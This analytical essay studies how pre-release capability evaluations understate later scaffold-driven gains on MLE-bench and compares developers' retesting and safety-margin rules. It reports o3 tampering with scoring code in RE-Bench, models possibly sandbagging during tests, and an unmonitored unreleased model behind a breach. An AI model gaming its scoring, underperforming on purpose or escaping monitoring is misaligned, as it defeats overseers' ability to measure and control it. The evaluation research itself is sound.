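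If this is right, scaffolds should help most on long tasks where the agent can measure its progress often and a better result is always possible. MLE-bench fits this best. MLRC-Bench also has objective scores, but a scaffold can't find a method by searching if the model never proposes it, and ML-Master's poor results on ResearchGym suggest that competition scaffolds don't fix this. RE-Bench would be a good test because its tasks are long and each pass or fail is based on a numerical score. The test would require running one model in several scaffolds with the same compute, and nobody seems to have published that comparison.

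## Developers' pre-release scores and later scores of the same models

OpenAI tests its models on MLE-bench before release and publishes the results in their system cards. Comparing those results with the scores outside teams later get from the same models shows how much a pre-release test can miss. The comparison is difficult because OpenAI uses only some of the tasks, doesn't describe its scaffold, and states few of the scores in the text of the cards. GPT-5 allows the best comparison because its card states one score in the text and two outside teams soon tested the model.

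### The 30 tasks in MLE-bench-30

The MLE-bench results in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) cover 30 of the 75 competitions. OpenAI describes these 30 as the most interesting and diverse of the tasks with under 50 GB of data and under ten hours, but doesn't explain what the ten hours measure. They can't be the time an experienced engineer would need, because Hambardzumyan and colleagues, who list the 30 competitions by name, count five high-complexity tasks among them, and those would take such an engineer more than ten hours.

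Of the other 25 tasks, 20 are medium complexity and five are low complexity. Low-complexity tasks make up 17% of the subset, compared with 29% of the full benchmark, so an agent that does well mainly on easy tasks will score lower on the subset. The subset also includes three of the four tasks with leaked answers (gesture recognition, kidney segmentation and smartphone location), which could raise an agent's medal rate by up to 10 points.

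The tasks in the subset differ a lot in difficulty for current agents. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro for 72 hours, its average rank was above the 92nd percentile on 23 tasks, below the 40th on six, and in between on one. On the smartphone task, one of the three runs came first and the other two were near the 5th percentile. A run that found the leaked log file would produce this pattern, but a lucky idea could too.

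### GPT-5 before and after release

OpenAI states only one MLE-bench score in the text of the GPT-5 card, 9% for ChatGPT agent, an earlier system that carries out tasks with tools such as a command line. This was the highest score in the comparison, so GPT-5 scored 9% or less. The 9% must be an average over several runs, because a single run on 30 tasks gives 6.7% for two medals and 10% for three.

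Seven weeks later, R&D-Agent with GPT-5 appeared on the public leaderboard at 35.11%, and Operand's entry followed at 39.56%. Subtracting 9 from 35 suggests a gain of 26 points, but the tests differed in almost every other respect:

| | OpenAI's test | R&D-Agent | Operand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 7 Aug 2025 | 26 Sep 2025 | 6 Oct 2025 |
| Tasks | 30 | 75 | 75 |
| Scaffold | not described | public code | code not public |
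| Hours per task | 24, up to 100 in some experiments | 12 | 24 |
| Model settings | maximum verbosity | not listed | low effort |
| Help from other models | none mentioned | none listed | three models |
| Medal rate (%) | 9 or less | 35.11 | 39.56 |

The difference in tasks is the easiest to correct for. Chan and colleagues have published grading reports for both GPT-5 entries, so anyone could work out the exact medal rate on the 30 tasks, but nobody seems to have published it. It can be estimated from the medal rates on low-, medium- and high-complexity tasks, $L$, $M$ and $H$, by weighting them as in the subset:

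$$\hat S_{30} = \frac{5L + 20M + 5H}{30}$$

This assumes that the 30 tasks are about as hard as the other tasks of the same complexity. Without this assumption, R&D-Agent's rate on the subset could be anywhere from 0% to 54%, because the subset might contain none of the tasks on which it won medals or as many of them as possible.

Five other agents have both the leaderboard figures and a published medal rate on the 30 tasks, so they can serve as a check:

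| Agent | Base model | All 75 | Estimate for the 30 | Published for the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRA-dojo | o3 | 31.6 | 27.4 | 25.8 |
| ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 56.4 | 53.6 | 52.2 |
| PiEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 61.3 | 59.2 | 54.4 |
| MLEvolve | Gemini 3 Pro | 61.3 | 59.0 | 57.8 |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 64.4 | 63.1 | 61.1 |
| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 35.1 | 29.1 | – |
| Operand | GPT-5 | 39.6 | 36.2 | – |

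The estimates are 1 to 5 points too high for all five, so the subset seems slightly harder than its mix of complexity levels suggests. PiEvolve and Famou-Agent 2.0 each have a second, weaker entry on the leaderboard, and if the published figures belong to those entries, the estimates are instead too low by 6 and 3 points respectively. A reasonable allowance is therefore 6 points either way, which puts GPT-5 on the 30 tasks at about 23–35% in R&D-Agent and 30–42% in Operand's scaffold.

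OpenAI's result is then at least 14 points below R&D-Agent's and 21 below Operand's. Leaks can't account for the whole gap. Even if both agents won medals on all three leaking tasks only because of the leaks, without those medals R&D-Agent would still score about 13% at the low end of its range and Operand about 20%. OpenAI's agent may also have had the leaking files.

### Most of the gap existed before release

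Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the 25.8% in that table's AIRA-dojo row to Gemini 3 Pro, but the leaderboard's only AIRA-dojo entry used o3, and the arithmetic suggests the 25.8% also came from o3. The entry's medal rates (55.00%, 21.97% and 21.67% for the three complexity levels) correspond to whole numbers of medals if the team ran the benchmark 20 times. Twenty runs of 30 tasks can give 25.8% (155 medals in 600 attempts), whereas three runs, the usual number, can give 25.6% or 26.7% but nothing in between.

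If the 25.8% is o3's score, AIRA2's 15-point lead over AIRA-dojo on these tasks with one processor comes partly from a newer model, so it isn't an estimate of what better organisation adds. Gemini 3 Pro's medal rates across scaffolds would also span 20 points rather than 35, from 41.1% in AIRA2 to 61.1% in Famou-Agent 2.0.

It also means that o3, an older model than GPT-5, won medals in about a quarter of attempts on the same 30 tasks in May 2025. Three months later, OpenAI gave 9% as the highest score in its comparison. The card generally compares GPT-5 with o3, so o3 was probably among the models that scored 9% or less. If so, o3 scored at least 16 points higher in Meta's scaffold than in OpenAI's test.

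Applying the same weights to the 2024 results gives 13.6% for o1-preview in AIDE and 6.5% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's best result in August 2025 is between these two scores, although its researchers had run AIDE ten months earlier. The allowance of 6 points is large compared with scores this low, so o1-preview may not really have done better than the August 2025 model. But newer models should have scored well above it in a scaffold of similar quality.

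GPT-5's gain came mostly from tools that already existed. R&D-Agent had been on the leaderboard since May 2025, and a version with o3 and GPT-4.1 reached 30.22% a week after GPT-5's release. Testing GPT-5 in one of the best public scaffolds in August would probably have produced a score much closer to the later ones. The rest of the rise, from about 29% to 36% on the 30 tasks, could have come from Operand's longer run or its helper models.

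Other benchmarks also suggest that GPT-5 depends heavily on its scaffold. Its scores on DeltaML-Bench and CORE-Bench more than tripled with better scaffolds, though the CORE-Bench tasks had also changed.

The reason for OpenAI's low result is uncertain. Its agent may have stopped early, as the general-purpose scaffolds did in the 2024 experiments. OpenAI gives the time limit but not how long the agent ran.

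### o1-preview and o3

OpenAI's earliest o1-preview score in the MLE-bench paper, obtained with AIDE, dates from a month after the model's release, so it isn't strictly a pre-release score. The best later result, from R&D-Agent, is 5.3 points higher on the full benchmark and about 3.5 points higher on the 30-task weighting (17.1% against 13.6%).

o1-preview's gain is much smaller than GPT-5's, possibly in part because OpenAI used a good scaffold from the start. Two models aren't enough to establish this, and the gain may also be small because few teams kept working with o1-preview after newer models came out.

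Scores also depend on how a developer counts attempts. The GPT-5 card gives OpenAI's measure as "bronze pass@1 or pass@n". Pass@1 is the chance of a medal in a single attempt, while pass@n counts a task as won if any of $n$ attempts succeeds. In 2024, o1-preview reached 34.1% on the full benchmark with eight attempts per task, about the same as GPT-5 in R&D-Agent with one. Reporting the eight-attempt score before release would have left little room for a later gain, but that score is a weaker measure of the model's reliability.

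OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) does not include MLE-bench among its self-improvement tests. The closest substitute is PaperBench, on which o3 scored 18%, below both o4-mini (24%) and the older o1 (23%). This is surprising, because o3 did better than o1 on most of the other tests of this kind, and it may mean that the scaffold didn't suit o3. In PaperCoder, o3 later scored 60.9%, but that is a code-only score, so it can't show whether the scaffold was the cause.

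The o3 figures on MLE-bench are therefore all from outside teams, and nothing published before release shows what OpenAI would have got.

### GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and the change of benchmark

OpenAI used the same 30 tasks for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The text of its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives no score and says only that GPT-5.2 did about as well as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version of the previous model built for long coding tasks. The text of OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) also gives no score, but says that GPT-5.4 did significantly better than the comparison models and that infrastructure problems kept OpenAI from reporting a score for GPT-5.3-Codex. The description of the test no longer includes a time limit.

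| Base model | OpenAI's result | Best later result on all 75 tasks (%) | Estimated or published for the 30 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 17.1% on all 75, after release | 22.4, R&D-Agent | 17 |
| o3 | MLE-bench not reported | 31.6, AIRA-dojo | 26 |
| GPT-5 | 9% or less on the 30 | 39.6, Operand | 36 |
| GPT-5.2 | similar to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | none | none |
| GPT-5.4 | well above earlier models | none | none |

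No outside team seems to have published an MLE-bench score for GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 alone. The closest entry, Disarray, used GPT-5.2-Codex with three other models and is flagged for leakage.

The missing comparison would be especially useful for GPT-5.4, because its CORE-Bench score depended heavily on the scaffold. If OpenAI's MLE-bench scaffold suits GPT-5.4 better than it suited GPT-5, some of the improvement between the two cards comes from that better fit and not from a more capable model.

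OpenAI switched to MLE-Bench Revised between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so comparing GPT-5.6's scores before and after release will need outside results on the revised tasks. Rerunning an older model, such as GPT-5, on the revised version would also show whether OpenAI's elicitation has improved.

### Scores as lower bounds

OpenAI acknowledges that its tests may miss some of what a model can do. In the o3 card, it warns that more scaffolding or better elicitation could substantially increase performance on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs. It repeats the warning for hacking challenges in the GPT-5.2 card, writing that the results "likely represent lower bounds". In the same card, it says of all its capability tests that it tried several elicitation methods, but that fine-tuning, longer runs or a different scaffold could bring out behaviour that neither it nor its outside testers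 had seen.

Several results in the cards show why the warning is needed:

- GPT-5.2 scored 11 points lower than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on a test of finding weaknesses in web applications. OpenAI notes that the older model can continue its work beyond the amount of text it can take in at once. A scaffold that summarises earlier work can give other models a similar ability.
- On questions about practical laboratory knowledge, no model beat the 80% consensus score of human experts. GPT-5.2 refused some of the questions, and if the refusals counted as correct answers, it would have scored 83.33%.
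- On SWE-Lancer, o4-mini lost marks because it didn't follow the submission format, and OpenAI expected that more elicitation would help.
- OpenAI ran its GPT-5 tests at a higher verbosity than customers could select. It notes that this setting can change scores, and that its launch announcement used a different one for SWE-bench Verified.

The second result is the most relevant to how a developer should interpret a low score, because changing how the tester treats the model's behaviour reverses the comparison with experts. This made no practical difference in that case because OpenAI had already decided to apply its safeguards for High biological capability to GPT-5.2.

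A model's score can also be too high if the tester counts cheating as success. Before o3's release, METR found that the model had tampered with the scoring code in 5 of 24 attempts at one RE-Bench task that asks for a faster GPU program. METR scored successful cheating as zero in its overall measure. An outside team that didn't check for cheating could later report a gain that came from the model exploiting the test.

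OpenAI provides confidence intervals with the GPT-5.2 results but warns that they can be too narrow on small task sets. The intervals cover the variation between attempts at the same task, but not all of the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. They also exclude the effect of the scaffold, which for GPT-5 was larger than any plausible variation between runs.

### Would the later scores have changed OpenAI's conclusions?

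OpenAI used these results to decide whether a model had reached "High" capability in AI self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework. In the GPT-5.2 card, it defines High as the equivalent of a strong mid-career research engineer. OpenAI took o3's weak results on realistic tasks as a sign that the model lacked the capability. It concluded that GPT-5 did not meet the thresholds, and it ruled out High for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

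OpenAI doesn't publish an MLE-bench score that would count as High, so later results can't be compared with a threshold. OpenAI would probably have reached the same conclusion about GPT-5 if the model had scored 36% instead of 9%, because an agent scoring 36% still fails to win a medal in most of the Kaggle contests, and those contests are more clearly defined than a research engineer's work.

OpenAI also tested whether models could diagnose 20 problems that had each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day. GPT-5 solved 2% of them, the highest score at the time. This result has the same weakness as the MLE-bench score, because it comes from OpenAI's own scaffold. The problems and code are internal, so no outside team can find out whether a better scaffold would help.

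The later scores would have changed the size of the margin. GPT-5's card suggests that its models could barely do this kind of work, but a public scaffold had already raised an older model to about a quarter of the medals. Before GPT-5's release, OpenAI assured METR that it knew of no elicitation technique or internal tool that would drastically improve performance. METR needed this assurance for its own tests, which were mostly of software tasks, so the MLE-bench results don't contradict it, but they do show that such an assurance can't safely be extended to other kinds of task.

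GPT-5.4 did much better on MLE-bench than its predecessors, so its result there was no longer reassuring. OpenAI had by then reduced its self-improvement tests to three. On the other two, GPT-5.4 was slightly ahead of earlier models at reproducing code changes made by OpenAI's staff, and it solved no more than 8.33% of 20 internal research problems. Ruling out High therefore depended heavily on the research problems. If a better scaffold quadrupled a score of 8.33%, as may have happened with GPT-5 on MLE-bench, the result would be about 33%. Whether that would still rule out the ability of a mid-career research engineer depends on how many of the problems such an engineer could solve alone, and OpenAI gives no human score for the test.

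These results also can't rule out a capability on their own, because they are only lower bounds on what a model can do. To rule out High, OpenAI also needs an estimate of how much the score could rise with more elicitation. The GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 cards include no such estimate for MLE-bench, although the public results for o3 and GPT-5 would have been enough for a rough one.

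## How long a pre-release assessment holds: safety margins and retesting rules

A developer that treats its scores as lower bounds must still estimate how much higher the model could score. It can allow a safety margin, calling the model safe only if its score is well below the level of concern. It can also give the finding an expiry date and then retest the model. The MLE-bench record gives a rough idea of how large a margin testers would have needed, and developers' policies show how far they have committed to either approach.

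### Why a finding can expire

The argument goes as follows:

1. Before release, a developer tests a model with some scaffold and run budget and gets a score $S_0$.
2. The score is below a threshold $T$, so the developer concludes that the model lacks the dangerous capability. The test supports only a narrower claim, that the model stayed below $T$ with the elicitation the developer tried.
3. After release, other people build better scaffolds and get higher scores from the same weights.
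4. One of those scores may reach $T$. The developer's conclusion is then false, although the model hasn't changed.
5. The developer therefore has to show that likely gains would leave the model below $T$, or else test it again before they could reach $T$.

Only step 3 is an empirical claim, and it holds for all five models with leaderboard entries from more than one date. A developer could object that it had already got nearly everything out of its model. That may be true on the low-complexity tasks, where several of the strongest agents stop at 80.3%, but it was clearly not true of GPT-5.

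Let $S^*(t)$ be the best score that any existing scaffold could get from the model at time $t$ after release. The gap between that score and the developer's own has two parts:

$$S^*(t) - S_0 = \underbrace{[S^*(0) - S_0]}_{\text{missed at release}} + \underbrace{[S^*(t) - S^*(0)]}_{\text{later progress}}$$

The finding holds while this gap is smaller than the margin $M = T - S_0$. The developer can miss less at release by testing the model in the best public scaffolds, but it can only forecast later progress.

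### A margin worked from the leaderboard

Suppose a developer had treated a 50% medal rate as its level of concern, though none does. Gemini 2.5 Pro's best result was 43.6% on 10 October 2025, a margin of 6.4 points. It was 44.0% in late November and 59.6% on 27 December, so the assessment stopped holding within about eleven weeks, almost entirely because of a single jump. An expiry date based on a steady weekly rate of improvement would have been too early for Gemini 2.5 Pro and too late for GPT-5, whose gain came in ten days.

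Gains by the same model on the board range from 4 to 16 points, and all but one came within about three months. A cautious tester could have set the safety margin at the largest gain seen for any earlier model. The table shows what that margin would have been on the day each model first appeared on the board, and the gain that followed.

| Base model | First entry | Largest gain known by then (points) | Gain that followed (points) | Covered? |
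|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 Jun 2025 | 5.3 | 7.1 | no |
| GPT-5 | 26 Sep 2025 | 7.1 | 4.4 | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 Oct 2025 | 7.1 | 16.0 | no |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7 Dec 2025 | 7.1 | 13.8 | no |

The margin would have held for one model in four. A margin of 16 points, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain, would have covered Gemini 3 Pro, but that gain wasn't known in time. Baidu's record entry arrived 20 days after Gemini 3 Pro's first entry. A developer would have even fewer gains to go on, because it has to set its margin before release.

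A margin based on a short record will sometimes fail. If gains have no trend, each of $n+1$ models is equally likely to have the largest one, so the next gain exceeds all $n$ earlier ones with probability $1/(n+1)$. With five gains on record, a margin of 16 points, the largest gain so far, would fail for the next model about one time in six. The two largest gains are also the two most recent, which may mean that gains are growing, but both may be overstated. The 16-point gain may include help from test scores, and Gemini 3 Pro's gain starts from an entry whose score was probably too low. Measured from PiEvolve's 24-hour entry a month later, Gemini 3 Pro gained only 3.1 points.

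These gains are measured from scores that outside teams got with good scaffolds, whereas a pre-release assessment starts from the developer's own score. On the 30 tasks that OpenAI uses, GPT-5 went from 9% or less to an estimated 36%, but a 16-point margin would have covered a rise only to 25%. The same margin would have been ample if OpenAI had started with R&D-Agent, at about 29%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 23.1% in AIDE and 59.6% in Famou-Agent 2.0, a gap of 36 points. A margin taken from the public record is therefore enough only if the tester starts with a scaffold about as good as the public ones.

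Stating the safety margin as a share of the remaining failures helps a little. The largest gain removed 28% of failures. The same reduction would raise OpenAI's 9% score to about 35%, close to the later estimate, but would raise Gemini 2.5 Pro's score in AIDE to only 45%.

### METR's margin for GPT-5

METR tested GPT-5 for three weeks before release and tentatively found that it was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to mislead researchers strategically about its capabilities or sabotage further AI development, or to replicate itself outside its developer's control. OpenAI published these three findings in the system card. METR also concluded that they held "with some margin" and would probably remain true after some further development, such as an improvement no greater than the one from o3 to GPT-5.

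That step can be measured with METR's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that a model completes half the time. METR measured 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5, which is 1.5 times as long. Another step of that size would take the horizon to about 3 hours 20 minutes. This margin is smaller than the uncertainty in the GPT-5 measurement, which had a 95% confidence interval of 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. METR could accept this because it considered the capabilities it saw far from sufficient for any of the three risks.

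METR stated the margin in terms of model development, but better scaffolds can use it up too. R&D-Agent is the only scaffold on the MLE-bench leaderboard with entries for both o3 (with GPT-4.1) and GPT-5. Its score was 4.9 points higher with GPT-5, which probably understates the improvement because GPT-5 had a shorter run. Scores with Gemini 2.5 Pro rose more than three times as much without a change of model. METR tested mostly software tasks, where scaffolds seem to matter less, so its margin was probably safer than it would have been on Kaggle problems.

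To rely on its results, METR also needed information that only OpenAI had. It asked OpenAI for background on three points:

- whether training had given the model any incentive to hide information or otherwise mislead the tests
- whether there was reason to expect a large jump in its ability to underperform on purpose or sabotage research
- whether METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's own researchers had seen

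OpenAI's assurance that it knew of no technique that would drastically improve performance covers only what it knew in August 2025, not techniques invented later. OpenAI also didn't define "drastically", though a rise from 9% to 29% on MLE-bench would surely count.

METR expected this approach to become inadequate for models closer to dangerous levels. It wrote that testing them will require much more rigorous methods, perhaps including fine-tuning to draw out their abilities.

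### Gains as equivalent training compute

The problem predates MLE-bench. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Tom Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Pablo Villalobos and Guillem Bas, December 2023) reviews published techniques that improve a model after its main training. It sorts them into five groups: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and generating better training data for fine-tuning.

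Different techniques help on different tests, so the four researchers converted each gain to a common unit. Let $P(C)$ be the score of a model trained with compute $C$, and $P'$ the score of the same model with the technique added. The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}, \qquad \text{where } P(C') = P'.$$

If ten times the training compute would add 10 points on some test, a scaffold that adds 7 points has a compute-equivalent gain of $10^{0.7}$, or about 5. Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the techniques they surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Where a technique required fine-tuning, the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

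Expressing gains as equivalent training compute matters for safety policy because developers have used training compute to decide when to test again. If a policy calls for new tests after a fourfold increase in compute, a single technique with a typical gain would improve a model more than that increase would.

The estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and their paper covers techniques from before 2024, when most models answered questions instead of working on a task for a day. Converting the 4 to 16 points into compute also requires knowing how MLE-bench scores rise with compute, and nobody seems to have published that curve.

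### How Anthropic's margin changed

Anthropic has tried both numerical margins and retesting intervals. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, records how they changed:

| Version | Retesting | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | after three months of progress | sixfold buffer |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of post-training improvements | a case that the model is far enough below the threshold |
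| 3.0 (February 2026) | a Risk Report every three to six months | no number |

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The sixfold buffer was meant to ensure that the tests would trigger a warning while a model was still well short of a dangerous level. By Davidson and colleagues' estimates, one ordinary technique could have used up most of that buffer.

Anthropic's review of the policy's first year says that tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods couldn't produce confident predictions of that kind (Anthropic, 2026). Some tests also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, although Anthropic judged that this probably hadn't hidden much of the model's ability. The latest tests at the time of the review finished three days late because the teams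 wanted to improve their elicitation, and Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests to avoid rushed work.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change a model's results. Version 2.2, from May 2025, allowed the company to release a model with its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but did not specify the size of that margin.

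Before version 3.0, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and promises to delay development only in certain situations, for example if it has a significant lead in highly capable models. An expired finding therefore has less automatic effect than before, because it leads to a new published analysis but not necessarily to a pause.

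Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, contains the current rules. Each Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's public models, so older models are reviewed at least every six months. A report may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication, so an analysis can be about seven months old when the next one appears. For comparison, the record on MLE-bench rose by 21 points in five months. The policy requires Anthropic to present evidence about the capabilities of every model covered, but it doesn't explicitly require rerunning old tests with new scaffolds.

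Anthropic also has to publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks. A better scaffold for an existing model doesn't trigger either requirement.

### Four sets of rules compared

OpenAI published the current version of its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, and Google DeepMind last substantially revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

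| Rules | What triggers a new assessment | Margin | Outside scaffolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | three to six months passing, a much more capable release, or a riskier internal model | no number | no specific rule |
| OpenAI | a new frontier model, a major new agent, or a significant change in how it offers an existing model | no number, but results count as lower bounds | test with the best available and watch for new techniques |
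| Google DeepMind | regular testing without a fixed interval | an alert level meant to give warning before the next round of tests | test with scaffolding that users are likely to add |
| EU code | market release, set points in a model's life, or a change that undermines the earlier reasoning, and six-monthly updates for the most capable models | a safety margin that allows for later gains and weak elicitation | match the scaffolds and tools of expected users |

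Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, also set numerical intervals. It aimed to retest models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Its alert levels now serve as a safety margin, and the company can test more often or lower the alert level if progress is too fast for that margin.

Of the four, only the EU code expressly calls for a margin against capability gains after the assessment, but it doesn't specify how large the margin should be. Its six-monthly update has exceptions, including for models whose capabilities and tools haven't changed and for developers about to release a more capable model. Whether a new outside scaffold counts as a change in a model's capabilities is open to interpretation.

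Suppose an outside team had achieved a result like Baidu's from December 2025, raising the score of one of these companies' models by 16 points on a test the company relied on. The EU code would probably require a new assessment if the result undermined the developer's reasoning. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would have grounds to retest but would decide for themselves whether to do so. Anthropic could wait for its next Risk Report.

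OpenAI has the clearest rule on scaffolds, but the rule didn't prevent the low GPT-5 result, which OpenAI published four months after the framework. The rule was written mainly to address people misusing models, so it may apply less strictly to self-improvement tests. Outsiders could tell the result was low only because MLE-bench is public.

Most of these rules depend on the developer's own account of what it did. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the transparency of the Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Version 3.4 of the policy requires an outside review when a report covers highly capable models and omits important information, or when Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to oversee it, asks for one.

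OpenAI's rules may soon change, since the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February by an international group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, describes the wider problem as an evaluation gap. It warns that results from tests before release don't reliably predict how a model will behave in use, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A better scaffold doesn't solve the second problem, because a model could hold back during a test in any scaffold.

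### Medal rates and danger thresholds

The margin calculation uses Kaggle medal rates, which show how much elicitation can add to a score but not how far any score is from a dangerous capability. The gains also depend on the task. On short software problems, GLM-5.3's and Kimi K3's scores varied by less than 2 points across three scaffolds, so a 16-point margin would be needlessly wide there. For biological or cyber tests, developers would need to collect similar records of how much the same model's score rises.

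Anthropic's threshold for automated research refers to AI that doubles the rate of progress in AI capabilities. In version 3.4, Anthropic gives an example in which a normal year brings a threefold increase in compute and a threefold improvement in algorithms, or ninefold overall. Doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold increase in a year. No benchmark score translates into that figure, which shows how hard it is to locate the danger level.

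The definition has also changed. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress, not researchers' productivity, which could double without doubling progress. In version 3.4, it excluded cases where AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes, and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A margin is the distance between a score and a threshold, so it can't be more precise than the threshold.

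Outside reviewers can therefore reach different conclusions about the same models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after 15 July, which is longer than the eleven weeks in which Gemini 2.5 Pro gained its 16 points.

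Anthropic then declared the threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a company filing of 10 November that bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Declaring a threshold met before a model has clearly reached it is another way to apply a safety margin. The company doesn't need to measure precisely how far a model is from the threshold, but the decision depends on its forecast, which outsiders can't easily check.

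### New releases and open weights

New models may arrive before old ones improve much. If a developer tests each new model well and finds it safe, its older, weaker models are probably safe too, so retesting them adds little. Anthropic's rule of publishing an extra analysis for a much more capable model fits this reasoning, as does the EU code's exception for an upcoming release.

The leaderboard partly supports using a new model's assessment to cover older models. Newer models nearly always score higher than older ones in the same scaffold, and few teams kept working on o1-preview once its successors were available. But the assessment can cover older models only if its elicitation is at least as good as what outsiders use on them. The developer seems to have tested GPT-5 in a worse scaffold than outsiders used for o3.

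A pre-release assessment doesn't cover other companies' models or older models with weaker safeguards. After release, the developer of a closed model can monitor its use, add restrictions or withdraw it, so the safety margin only has to cover score growth until the next test and during the time needed to respond. With three months between tests and one month to respond, the margin has to cover four months of growth.

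DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1's weights in January 2025, so anyone with a copy can keep running the model, whatever later tests find. Its medal rate rose by 7 points in twelve weeks, and the leaderboard records no involvement from DeepSeek in that rise. Because an open model can't be recalled, an expiry date on its assessment doesn't help, and its safety margin needs to cover all the gains anyone will ever get from it.

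Outsiders can also train open weights further, as Zhou and colleagues did with Qwen3-30B. The same-model gains on the board measure only what scaffolds add, so they understate how much an open model could improve. OpenAI's framework accounts for this by treating a weight release as a reason for a new assessment and including fine-tuning in the elicitation. For open-weight models, the most expensive elicitation is worth doing before release, when the developer can still decide to keep the model closed.

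### Models in use before release

A developer usually runs a new model internally for weeks or months before releasing it to the public. METR noted in the GPT-5 card that the risks it had tested for also apply to internal use and to theft of the weights, so if it had found a serious problem, the best time to act would already have passed. It recommended assessing such risks before or during training, with a margin for further development.

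A year later, an unreleased OpenAI model was behind the breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped. It now requires monitoring for its most capable training runs, which takes about 20% more compute.

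A retesting rule that starts at release can't catch an incident like this. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some unreleased models, including any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. But Anthropic can take up to 30 days to add the extra analysis after deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, so the model may be in use before the analysis is done.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed assessing models earlier. Under the plan, as Mathur describes it in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would also test models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.

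Developers who assess a model before training have to predict its abilities from older models and then allow for scaffolds that nobody has built yet, so they need a wider margin than they would for a test at release. They could estimate part of that margin by rerunning their previous models in current scaffolds and publishing the gains. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists, as a limitation of its misalignment analysis, the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale. If that happens, even a good record of past gains would give too small a margin.
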